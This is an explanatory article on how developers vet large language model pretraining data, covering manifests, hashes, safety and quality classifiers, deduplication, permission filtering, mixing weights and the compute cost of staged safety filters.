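# Vetting the training data of large language models: corpus selection, safety scores, manifests and verification files

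## What is a pretraining corpus, and what records describe it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. They then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. Most of the corpus usually comes from the public web, which contains textbooks and recipes but also spam, abuse and instructions for making weapons. Developers therefore vet the corpus by deciding which documents to train the model on, and some publish records so that outsiders can check what they did.

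### Pretraining and its scale

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. Suppose the text runs "never mix bleach with" and the next token is "acid". If the model gave "acid" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained their model this way on about 400 billion tokens, using windows of 4,097 tokens that each yield 4,096 predictions.

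The training procedure does not separate knowledge from behaviour. To predict chemistry pages well, the weights have to encode some chemistry, and to predict abusive forum threads well, they have to encode how abusive people write. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) measured the effect on knowledge. It started with a model of 2.3 billion weights that had been trained on 320 billion tokens of web text, then trained copies of it on 80 billion more tokens from different collections. The copy trained further on general web text solved 4.8 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, while the copy trained on FineMath 3+, a collection of mathematical web pages, solved 26.4 percent.

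A document is one unit of the corpus, such as a web page, a paper or a file of code, and developers usually keep or drop it whole. Many of the documents come from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes monthly copies of public web pages. Its crawl for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Datasets built from many crawls are larger. For example, *Essential-Web v1.0* contains 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand tokens per document.

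Developers train on a selection from such pools. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose data, code and weights are all public. Its developers gathered a pool of 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens, and drew from it a training mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76 percent of the tokens in the mix, academic PDFs 14 percent and computer code 7 percent. A person who glanced at one document in the mix every second, without sleep, would need more than 120 years to finish. The corpus for the Brazilian-Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B* (2026) is much smaller, at 33.7 million documents and about 20.1 billion tokens, but it is still far more than a team could read.

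The same text can have different token counts, because each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens using its developers' own tokenizer, and estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the others they compared. The number of tokens per word also varies with the kind of text. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that in a large open collection, government documents average about 1.6 tokens per word and code about 3.6.

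### One record for one web page

Nobody can read the whole corpus, so programs label each document and developers work from the labels. The table shows an invented record for a page that warns swimming pool owners about dangerous chemical mixtures.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source address | example.org/pool-care/chlorine |
| Crawl date | 12 August 2026 |
| Hash (SHA-256, shortened) | 7d3e…b90c |
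| Language | English |
| Quality score | 0.81 out of 1 |
| Safety score | 3 out of 5 |
| Classifier version | 2.1 |
| Decision | Removed (threshold 3) |

A manifest is a machine-readable list of what a dataset contains, and this record could be one row of it. Here the manifest lists every page the developer considered, so it still has a row for the removed page. If it listed only the finished dataset's pages, an outsider could not see from it what the filter removed.

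The hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, the most common method, always gives 64 characters, and any change to the input gives an entirely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone with a copy of the pool page can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the record. Ettinger and colleagues also use hashes to find identical web pages in their pool, since exact duplicates have the same hash.

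A safety score is a safety classifier's rating of how harmful a document's content is, given as a number or level. The classifier is usually a small trained model. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for instance, a language model gives each document in a sample a score from 0 to 5 and a brief reason, such as "financial advice" or "terrorism". The record should include the classifier's version, because a later version may score the same document differently.

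To decide which documents to remove, the developer sets a threshold, the score at or above which a document counts as harmful. The pool page is removed at a threshold of 3 but not at 4. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also treats a score of 3 or more as harmful, and such documents make up 4.7 percent of the documents in its corpus after duplicates are removed.

But the pool page is harmless, and arguably useful. Precision and recall measure how often a classifier makes such mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful documents that the classifier flags. If 50 of 1,000 pages are harmful and the classifier flags 40 pages, 30 of them harmful, its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. If the developer then lowers the threshold and the classifier flags 100 pages,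 45 of them harmful, recall rises to 90 percent and precision falls to 45 percent. *Safety Pretraining* deliberately favors recall by scoring each document in two ways and keeping the higher score.

A verification file is any file that a developer publishes so that others can check data or training. For the invented corpus, it might be a list of hashes, one for each shard (a large file into which developers pack documents), with the developer's digital signature. To check a downloaded shard, an outsider computes its hash and looks for it in the list. Developers can also combine many hashes into one, for example with a Merkle tree.

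### The same records under other names

The terms "manifest", "safety score" and "verification file" have no standard definitions, and projects use other words for the same things. Common Crawl publishes "file lists" and a "URL index", both of which serve as manifests. One of the file lists in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) covers the 100,000 files that hold the captured pages. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes the URL index as one row per page with its host, language, file type and a pointer to the stored content. Donaghy and colleagues use the term "corpus manifests" for records that, together with a starting number for the random number generator, fix the exact order in which documents enter training.

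Safety scores often appear alongside other labels. *propella-1* (2026) defines 18 "properties" for each document, including safety and personal data, in a structured format that lets developers filter on any combination. Its designers argue that a single number loses information, since a document can be well written, advanced and unsafe at once. The records for *Manacá-1B* are simpler, with each shard listing its source, a quality score and a language tag for every document so that others can audit the mix later.

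Verification files vary the most. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, calls a dataset release of 806 shards and about 805 billion tokens "sealed" and prints one SHA-256 hash for it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed "attestations" that list dataset versions and their hashes. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for models that work on images and tables, produces an "AI bill of materials", modeled on a manufacturer's parts list. It also produces a "link file" containing hashes, which a checker compares with those of the actual data and model.

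Some developers describe their filtering in prose. The paragraph on safety filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material the developer filtered, but it gives no threshold, error rate or document count, so an outsider has no figures to recompute.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Such records can support three claims. The integrity claim is that the dataset is the one its publisher describes, unchanged. The safety claim is that the dataset is safe by a stated measure, for example that no document scores 3 or more under version 2.1 of the classifier. The training claim is that the developer trained a given model on this dataset and nothing else.

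Suppose a laboratory publishes a corpus of 100 shards with a list of their hashes, and makes all three claims about the corpus and a model. An outsider has a copy of the shards. Each row of the table describes a different scenario in which exactly one of the claims is true of that copy.

| What happened | Unchanged? | Safe by the stated measure? | Model trained on this and nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|
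| The copy is exactly what the laboratory published, but shard 17 contains pages that score 4, and the laboratory also trained the model on a private collection of forum posts. | Yes | No | No |
| After training, someone replaced shard 17 with encyclopedia articles, and every page in the copy now scores below 3. | No | Yes | No |
| After the laboratory listed the hashes but before training, someone replaced shard 17 with pages that score 4. The laboratory trained the model on the altered shards and on nothing else. | No | No | Yes |

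The outsider can detect a replaced shard by comparing hashes, whatever the shard contains, and can find the pages that score 4 by running the classifier again. Neither check can find the private forum posts, because none of the outsider's files contain them.

Integrity claims have the same limit outside machine learning. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026), a mathematics paper, comes with 98.9 gigabytes of proof files and a manifest of their hashes. It warns that an unchanged hash does not make a file's assertions true, and supplies a separate program to check the mathematics. The closest equivalent for a training corpus is the safety classifier, which is far less reliable than a proof checker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* re-examined 975 documents that its classifier had rated severe, confirmed 2.7 percent as severe and found 61 percent benign. The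 classifier's typical mistakes included safety data sheets, which are similar to the invented pool page. An outsider may therefore learn rather little about harm from a safety claim, even if it is true by its stated measure.

The training claim is the hardest to support. A signed attestation ties a statement about data to a particular model file and to whoever signed it, but a developer can sign an incomplete list. Repeating the training is not conclusive either, because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, computers round as they add and different hardware adds in different orders, so an honest rerun of a published recipe ends with slightly different weights. That difference could conceal the use of undisclosed data. Their remedy is to fix the order of every operation so that others can reproduce any training step exactly. They note that such an audit does not remove biases from the model,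 so it supports the training claim but not the safety claim.

Proving that a model was trained on a given dataset and nothing else requires evidence of what was excluded as well as what was included. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to certify a training run that covers both. Even an open developer may not have an exact copy of the data it trained on. The training mixes that Ettinger and colleagues released are, by their own account, reconstructions of the data they sampled during the actual runs. An outsider can check the hashes of those files to confirm that the reconstruction arrived intact, but has to trust that it matches the original run or test the match some other way.

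## How are documents chosen for the corpus?

Developers choose documents with a pipeline, a series of programs that each remove or label some documents and pass on the rest. Ettinger and colleagues published the counts for Dolma 3, the corpus they built for Olmo 3. Its web pages come from 104 Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left | Removed by the step |
|---|---|---|
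| Crawl | 252.6 billion | |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | about 67% |

About one in 80 crawled documents reached the training mix. Simple rules and the removal of copies eliminated most of the others before any program had judged the quality of the writing.

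### Text extraction and rules

If an earlier copy of the invented pool page was in those snapshots, Common Crawl would have stored it as HTML, with menus, a cookie notice and links around the warning about chemicals. An extraction program would keep the article and drop the rest.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that the choice of extraction program affects the finished model. They assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens in about 200 billion documents from all Common Crawl data before 2023. They then compared models trained on different data with the same training recipe. One measure averages results on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. On this measure, models with 1.4 billion weights scored 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text from two dedicated extraction programs, but only 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text files that Common Crawl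 supplies.

Ettinger and colleagues next filtered pages by rules, first dropping those whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They then removed pages that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or contained repeated text or common spam phrases. A small classifier identified each page's language, and only English pages were kept. The pool page would probably pass all of these tests, but a Portuguese translation would not, however useful it was. Of these steps, only the blocklist targets offensive content, and it checks just the address, so the same text at an unlisted address gets past it.

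### Removing copies

A page that stays online for years appears in many crawls, and other sites copy it. Comparing hashes finds exact copies, but a copy with a different footer has a different hash. To find near-copies, programs list every short sequence of words in each document, such as every run of five. The overlap between two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. If the pool page and a copy on a shop's website share 200 sequences and each has 25 of its own, the overlap is 200 out of 250, or 0.8.

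Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The program applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their overlap. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used 128 hash functions, so the pool page and its copy would share the smallest result for about 102 of them. Ettinger and colleagues used MinHash to group likely copies, checked the overlap within each group directly, and kept the most recently crawled version. They also deleted passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, such as standard footers, but kept at least one copy of each.

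The order of the steps affects how much compute they use. Rules run early because they need little compute, while scoring text with a neural network needs much more. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used about 579 hours of GPU time to compute safety scores for 1.15 trillion tokens of the Dolma 3 mix, even though it scored repeated documents only once per shard.

The order of the filters can also change the result. If two filters each compare a document's score with a fixed cutoff, the same documents remain whichever runs first. The order can matter when a filter removes a fixed share of the documents. Suppose 1,000 pages include 100 copies of one very abusive post, and a safety filter removes the worst 5 percent. If the safety filter runs first, it removes 50 copies of the post. Deduplication then reduces the other 50 to one, which stays in the corpus. If deduplication runs first, 901 pages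 remain, and the safety filter removes the worst 45, including the post.

### How a quality classifier works

A quality classifier estimates how useful a document would be for training. Developers usually choose some documents as positive examples and ordinary web text as negative examples, then train a small model to tell them apart. Li and colleagues used about 400,000 documents, half of them positive. The positive examples were instructions with answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Their classifier, fastText, uses only a document's words and pairs of adjacent words. It represents each as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the result to compute the probability that the document belongs with the positive examples.

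Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10 percent of documents to create DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. When they compared filters, a model trained without any such classifier scored 27.5 on the 22 tasks. A model trained on text chosen by fastText scored 30.2, higher than with any of six alternatives. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. Ranking pages by the links between them, as early search engines did, gave 26.1, which was worse than using no classifier.

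The choice of positives also had a large effect. In models with 6.9 billion weights, the instructions and Reddit posts gave a score of 41.0, while Wikipedia articles gave 35.7. Keeping the top 20 percent instead of the top 10 lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. Li and colleagues caution that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The gap of more than five points between the two sets of positives is harder to dismiss as noise. The ranking of datasets at 1.4 billion weights also closely matched the ranking at 6.9 billion (a correlation of 0.96).

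They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for identifying good training data. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to examples that have raised benchmark scores, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning, so a well-written poem may score badly.

Developers have since changed both the examples used to train quality classifiers and how strictly they filter. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier whose negative examples come from the 50th to 75th percentile of another quality classifier's scores, so it learns to separate useful pages from fluent but unhelpful ones rather than from obvious junk. They keep the top 10 percent in each language. Donaghy and colleagues keep the documents in FineWeb-Edu with an educational score of at least 3, which are about 25 percent of the total. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training*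 (2026) removes only about 3 percent of the English text. Readers therefore learn little from the label "quality-filtered" unless the developer also publishes the threshold.

### How a safety filter differs

A safety classifier can have the same design as a quality classifier, and developers can train the two together. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus of about 320 billion tokens in 372 million documents. Its developers had a large language model rate 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on those ratings to filter the rest.

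Quality and safety classifiers rate documents for different things, and developers check the ratings differently. Developers can test a quality classifier by training a model on the documents it selects and measuring the model's scores. To test whether a safety classifier labels documents correctly, they need separate judgments of which documents are harmful, and people often disagree about which ones are.

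Jin and colleagues filter for safety and quality separately. They started with about 68 billion English documents from Common Crawl, applied rules and removed near-copies. They then filtered for safety with a blocklist of about 13 million web domains, another of 36,289 words, and classifiers for toxic and pornographic text. This left 2.22 trillion tokens that they call safe. They used two more classifiers, for advertising and fluency, to help select 1.0 trillion of those tokens (45 percent) as high quality. These totals do not show what share the safety filters removed, because the starting figure counts documents and the later ones count tokens.

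More than half of the text that passed the safety filters therefore failed the quality selection. An advertisement for pool chemicals can be safe but poor training material, while a fluent pornographic story could pass both quality classifiers. Because Jin and colleagues filtered for safety first, they could select a full trillion tokens from text already judged safe. Filtering for safety after the quality selection would have left them with fewer than a trillion.

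### What a quality filter does to harmful text

Quality filters also change the amount of harmful text, although developers do not design them for that. Suppose 1,000 pages include 40 abusive rants and 10 clear guides to making poisons. A classifier that favors good explanations keeps 100 pages, among them 1 rant and 5 guides. The number of harmful pages falls from 50 to 6, but their share rises from 5 to 6 percent, and the share of poison guides rises from 1 to 5 percent. If the developer trains on a fixed number of tokens, the training text includes more about poisons than it would without the filter.

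Text that safety classifiers rate as harmful remains in corpora after quality filtering. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a corpus of 500 billion tokens drawn from the finished Dolma 3 mix, and about 27.6 billion of them come from documents with a safety score of 3 or more. The true amount may be much lower, because its classifier rated many harmless pages as severe. Dolma 3 deliberately repeats high-quality documents, and the corpus keeps these repeats, so a harmful document with a high quality score may appear several times.

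Some developers nevertheless rely on a quality filter in place of a safety filter. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first models in the Swiss family that Xu and colleagues extend, describes a toxicity filter for nine languages that removes the worst-scoring 5 percent of documents in each. The developers did not apply it to two datasets of educational web pages, reasoning that selection for educational content had already filtered them. That is plausible for the bigotry and abuse this filter targets, but it would be a poor reason to skip a filter for dangerous instructions, which can closely resemble educational text.

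Gaps in filtering carry over when developers build on each other's datasets. Li and colleagues filtered harmful content out of DCLM-Baseline only by web address, and they warn that some may remain. Donaghy and colleagues use DCLM-Baseline as one of their sources and rely on its publishers' filtering. They add only three filters, for educational score, for the license and size of code files, and for empty documents, and none of these screens for harm.

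Strict safety filtering can make a model worse at some tasks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested quality and toxicity filters separately. The models trained on the most heavily toxicity-filtered data produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxicity. Filtering C4, a large web corpus, for toxicity also lowered question-answering performance in most subject areas.

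### Selection by permission

A useful, harmless page can still be off limits. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre set out to train *Apertus* only on data they had permission to use. Site owners can refuse permission through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Crawlers normally check the file only when they visit, so if the owner of the pool site blocked AI crawlers in 2024, a 2019 copy of the page would still be in Common Crawl's archive.

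*Apertus* applies robots.txt opt-outs retroactively. Its developers fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text. They then applied those restrictions to all their crawl data, which goes back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale crawling from the supercomputing center, for purposes such as fetching these files to check for refusals, triggered alerts at outside internet providers because it resembled a denial-of-service attack. If anyone had blacklisted the center's addresses, other scientific projects there would have lost access to services they needed.

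The rule keeps a site's pages if its robots.txt file is unavailable. Xu and colleagues show how much this default matters for MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding the domains that have opted out removes about 2 percent of the data, whereas keeping only domains that appear in an existing database of robots.txt files would discard about 96 percent. The rule also works by domain, so it does not exclude a copy of the pool page on a site that has not opted out. When an image dataset records only the address of a hosting service, the developers cannot tell whose refusal applies, so they note that the filter is unavailable.

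In a separate check of licenses, Xu and colleagues exclude material licensed only for noncommercial or research use, and material under share-alike terms, which require adaptations to carry the same license. For medical and satellite-image collections assembled from many sources, they approve individual sources or records instead of relying on the collection's license. They publish their decisions in a spreadsheet that lists dataset versions and licenses.

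Personal data should be removed without discarding the whole page, since a useful page may contain a single private email address. *Apertus* uses pattern matching to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It does not do this in mathematics and code, because the patterns often match harmless text there. These patterns cannot detect a sentence that describes a named person's illness.

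Ettinger and colleagues instead removed whole documents from their academic PDFs. They used language models to detect personal data and identify the type of document, and they asked whether that type is meant for the public. A conference paper that states its authors' names and employers can stay, but a bank statement with the same details is removed. This step removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs that reached it.

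### Mixing weights

The last decision is how often to train the model on each source. Dividing a source's tokens in the Dolma 3 training mix by its tokens in the pool gives the average number of times Olmo 3 trained on it, which was about 0.55 for web pages, 3.0 for code and 4.5 for mathematical web pages. Developers call these proportions mixing weights. A document from a heavily weighted source can influence the model several times as much as an equally long document from another source.

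Ettinger and colleagues set the weights by training many small models, each with 30 million parameters and a different mix of sources, and measuring how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions. For each task, they fitted a formula that estimates the result of any mix. They then searched for the mix with the best estimated average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. For web pages, they chose weights for 24 topics, using labels developed in *Organize the Web* (2025). The resulting mix strongly favored science and software. On a larger test model, the new topic mix improved the average result, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. None of these tests measures harm, and if technical pages contain more dangerous knowledge than the pages they displace, this method increases the model's exposure to it.

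Quality scores then determine how often each page appears within its topic. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. If every page in between appeared once, that top 5 percent would make up 39 percent of the topic's training text. Donaghy and colleagues, by contrast, train the model on each document at most once.

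Adding curated text can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the rest of the training data. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources, the score of a model trained on C4 rose from 23.7 to 25.9, but that of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline fell from 31.1 to 29.9. They took the proportions from earlier models, so a mix tuned to the data might still help.

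The weight given to each type of data often changes during training as well. In *Apertus 1.5*, mathematics and code make up 15 percent of the text-only data in the first two stages and about 41 percent in the third, when the developers turn to higher-quality sources. Any record of the training data therefore has to cover each stage. *Manacá-1B* has a simpler corpus of 73 percent web text, 24 percent legal text and 3 percent encyclopedia articles.

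Xu and colleagues had to discard their first run of the smaller *Apertus 1.5* model, partly because they hadn't realized that its training mix lacked the selected English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The files were spread across team members' personal directories with no single manifest, so the launch scripts found only some of them.

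## How does a document get a safety score?

A safety filter has to score every document in the pool, so a developer's choice of method depends heavily on how much compute each document takes. Searching for words on a list takes the least, and running a large language model over the full text takes the most. Developers often clear most documents with a test that takes little compute and use a more intensive one on the rest.

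### Word lists

A blocklist filter counts how many listed terms appear in a document and flags the document if there are enough. It needs no neural network and runs on ordinary processors. To find text related to biological weapons, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, flagged documents that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178, such as "siderophore metabolism" and "newcastle disease virus". Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, searched for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their word-list method measures density, the number of listed names relative to the document's length. Density corrects for the fact that a long textbook can easily reach two matches by accident, but it also gives a low score to a long document with one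 dangerous page.

Word lists miss harmful text that uses ordinary words. *Safety Pretraining* tested a profanity checker on web pages that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had already scored for safety. The checker flagged only 9 percent of the pages with a score of 3 or more, partly because the scores also cover crime, violence and bad advice, none of which requires swearing. Lists of dangerous terms also flag harmless text. The invented pool page would match "toxic gas" even though it aims to prevent one.

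### Word statistics and embeddings

The fastText classifier, which Li and colleagues used to select good training text, can also detect harmful text if developers train it on harmful and harmless examples instead. Chen and colleagues built one this way and report that it takes orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model. The phrase "toxic gas" might raise the pool page's score, for instance, while "test kit" lowers it. Because the classifier averages over the whole document, it loses nearly all information about word order. A page that forbids a mixture and a page that recommends it may therefore score about the same.

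An embedding model is a neural network that converts a passage into a list of numbers, *x*, and gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. Developers add a small final layer to turn *x* into a safety score. This layer has a separate set of weights, *w*ₖ, for each possible score *k* from 0 to 5. For each score, it multiplies each number in *x* by the matching weight and adds the products to get a total, *s*ₖ. The probability of score *k* is e^*s*ₖ divided by the sum of e^*s* over all six scores, and the document gets the score with the highest probability.

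Many embedding models accept only short passages, often 512 tokens. *Safety Pretraining* therefore splits each document into chunks and uses the highest chunk score as the document's score. This catches a dangerous page inside an otherwise harmless book, but it also makes false alarms more likely for long documents. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 chunks has an 18 percent chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰).

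### Prompted language models

A developer can also give a language model the document and written scoring instructions, then ask for a score. Such a model can consider context, including whether a page describes a mixture to warn people about it. But it needs much more computation. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 50 times as much computation per token as an embedding model with 137 million.

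Long instructions increase the computation needed to label each document. The full labeling instructions for *propella-1* take about 14,000 tokens, many times the length of a typical web page. Its developers gave them to several large models to label a sample of documents, then trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to produce the same labels from a prompt of about 800 tokens. The largest of the three labels 27 documents per second on one H100, a data-center GPU, or a million documents in 10.3 GPU-hours. The developers have released more than three billion of its annotations, each with a safety rating on a five-level scale.

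Content filters sometimes stopped commercial models from labelling problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand. The developers measured accuracy as agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model, and acknowledge that this could hide errors the models share. They also advise against using the safety labels in place of dedicated content moderation.

### Comparing two losses

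Another method uses the pretraining loss, which is low when a model predicts a document's tokens well. Chen and colleagues computed each document's loss under a general model and a "canary" model specialized in text about weapons. They made one canary by training the general model further on harmful documents, and another by putting harmful documents in the prompt as examples. A document counts as harmful if its loss is much lower under the canary than under the general model.

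Suppose a document's average loss per token is 2.6 under the general model and 1.9 under the canary. The difference is 0.7, so the canary gave the actual tokens about twice the probability on average (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0). A standard copyright notice might have a loss of 0.4 under both models. Its loss is lower than the first document's, but the difference between the models is zero, so the method does not flag it.

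This method requires only examples of harm, not a written definition. But it takes a lot of compute, because two models have to process each document, and Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, for both. The canary also learns the vocabulary of its examples, so it may predict a laboratory safety manual unusually well.

### The SafeLM scorer

*Safety Pretraining* combines an embedding classifier with a prompted model to score data for SafeLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Its developers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages using this rubric.

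| Score | Level | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Suitable for all audiences |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, casual mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Mild medical advice without a disclaimer, brief mention of political beliefs |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes, brief mention of weapons or self-harm |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed legal advice that could lead to harm |
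| 5 | Highly unsafe | Violent threats, instructions for harmful acts, private details disclosed without consent |

A document gets the highest score that applies to any part of it. Scores reflect whether text is suitable for the public, schools and general audiences, so they resemble film ratings more than estimates of danger. A news report that briefly mentions a shooting can score 3. A violent threat scores 5, the same as instructions for making a weapon, even though the threat teaches the model nothing dangerous.

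The developers then trained embedding classifiers to reproduce the labels. The training data described in an appendix consists of 30,000 randomly chosen web pages and 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two public datasets. Most of the web pages are safe and score 0, so a classifier could be right most of the time by always predicting 0. To prevent this, the developers gave errors on higher-scoring pages more weight in training, 100 times as much for the larger classifiers.

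The developers compared five small language models on 128 pages to choose the prompted model. The Llama models tended to score too high. One of them gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The developers chose Qwen 2.5-7B, which scores documents with the same rubric GPT-4o-mini used.

Each document's final score is the higher of the two scores from the embedding classifier and Qwen, so the combination misses a harmful page only if both do. The developers tested this on held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. Of the pages with a reference score of 3 or more, the embedding classifier found 68 percent, Qwen 52 percent and the combination 75 percent. The combination would have found about 85 percent if the two classifiers' errors were independent, so they tend to miss the same pages.

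The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its matrix of counts for the combined scorer implies 87 percent instead of 75. But that matrix probably describes some other combination, because it contains 71 pages with a reference score of 0 and a combined score of 4 or 5, while the separate matrices for the two scorers allow at most 29.

Taking the higher score also keeps every false alarm from either scorer. *MONET* (2026), a dataset of images with captions, similarly removes an image if any one of three detectors flags it. Its developers accept some false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Wrongly removing some images or documents matters less to a developer with plenty to spare than to one working with a small language or a specialized field.

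### The Data Safety Report Card

*Safety Pretraining* also proposes that publishers release a Data Safety Report Card with every pretraining dataset. The first part shows what share of a sample received each safety score. In the held-out test set, for instance, GPT-4o-mini gave 85 percent of pages a 0 and 5 percent a score of 3 or more.

The second part of the card shows how often phrases from each of 14 categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and elections, occur per million tokens. The developers wrote about 50 phrases for each category and counted exact matches with the search tool Infini-gram. In their own data, groups of documents with lower safety scores also had fewer matches, so the two parts of the card are broadly consistent.

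The phrase counts measure topics more than harm. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and "do it yourself", so crisis-support pages and home-repair guides would make a dataset look worse. The privacy list includes "home address" and "medical record", which occur in many harmless documents. The card is most useful for comparing versions of one dataset, or datasets with similar topics, if the publishers used the same scorer.

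### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove a narrower kind of text, which they call biothreat proxy knowledge. This is biology close enough to a weapon recipe to stand in for one safely in experiments. They started from a public collection of 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had selected for this purpose, along with 66,360 papers on general biology.

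The blocklist consists of technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model from Meta, extracted from 15,231 of the selected papers and confirmed as relevant. A term stayed on the list only if the selected papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. A document with fewer than two blocklist terms stays in the corpus without further checks. This rule clears 91.6 percent of the documents for the main stage of pretraining and 90.6 percent of those for midtraining, the final stage with more high-quality text.

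In a test on documents based on the scientific papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. Adding web documents to the test lowered precision to 44 percent, so more than half of the flagged documents were false alarms. Recall stayed at 98 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues had taken their labelled web documents from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not show whether the blocklist misses dangerous web pages that use everyday words.

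The second stage sends flagged documents to ModernBERT-Large, a small neural network that can process up to 8,192 tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 contained proxy knowledge. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on papers might fail to recognize the same facts in other forms. They also had Llama label about 75,000 web documents. If any chunk of a document scores above the threshold, the classifier rejects the whole document.

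Checking documents against the blocklist first avoids most of the compute needed to run the classifier. Let *c*₁ be the compute needed to check a document against the blocklist, *c*₂ the compute needed to run the classifier on it, and *e* the share of documents that reach the classifier. The average compute per document is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. With *e* around 0.085 and *c*₁ close to zero, this is about one-twelfth of the compute needed to classify every document. O'Brien and colleagues list the operations for each part of the work, shown here as a share of the operations needed to train one of their models.

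| Work | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| Rewriting documents with a language model | 0.42% |
| Labelling with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14% |
| Training ModernBERT | 0.02% |
| Running ModernBERT on flagged documents | 0.25% |
| Total | 0.83% |

Assuming that flagged documents are of average length, running ModernBERT without the blocklist would have taken about 2.9 percent of training compute and brought the total to about 3.5 percent, which is still practical. The blocklist matters much more when the second stage is a large model. Training took about 8.3 operations per weight per token, and scoring takes about 2, so scoring the whole corpus once with a model as large as the one being trained would take 24 percent of the training compute. Scoring only the flagged documents would take about 2 percent.

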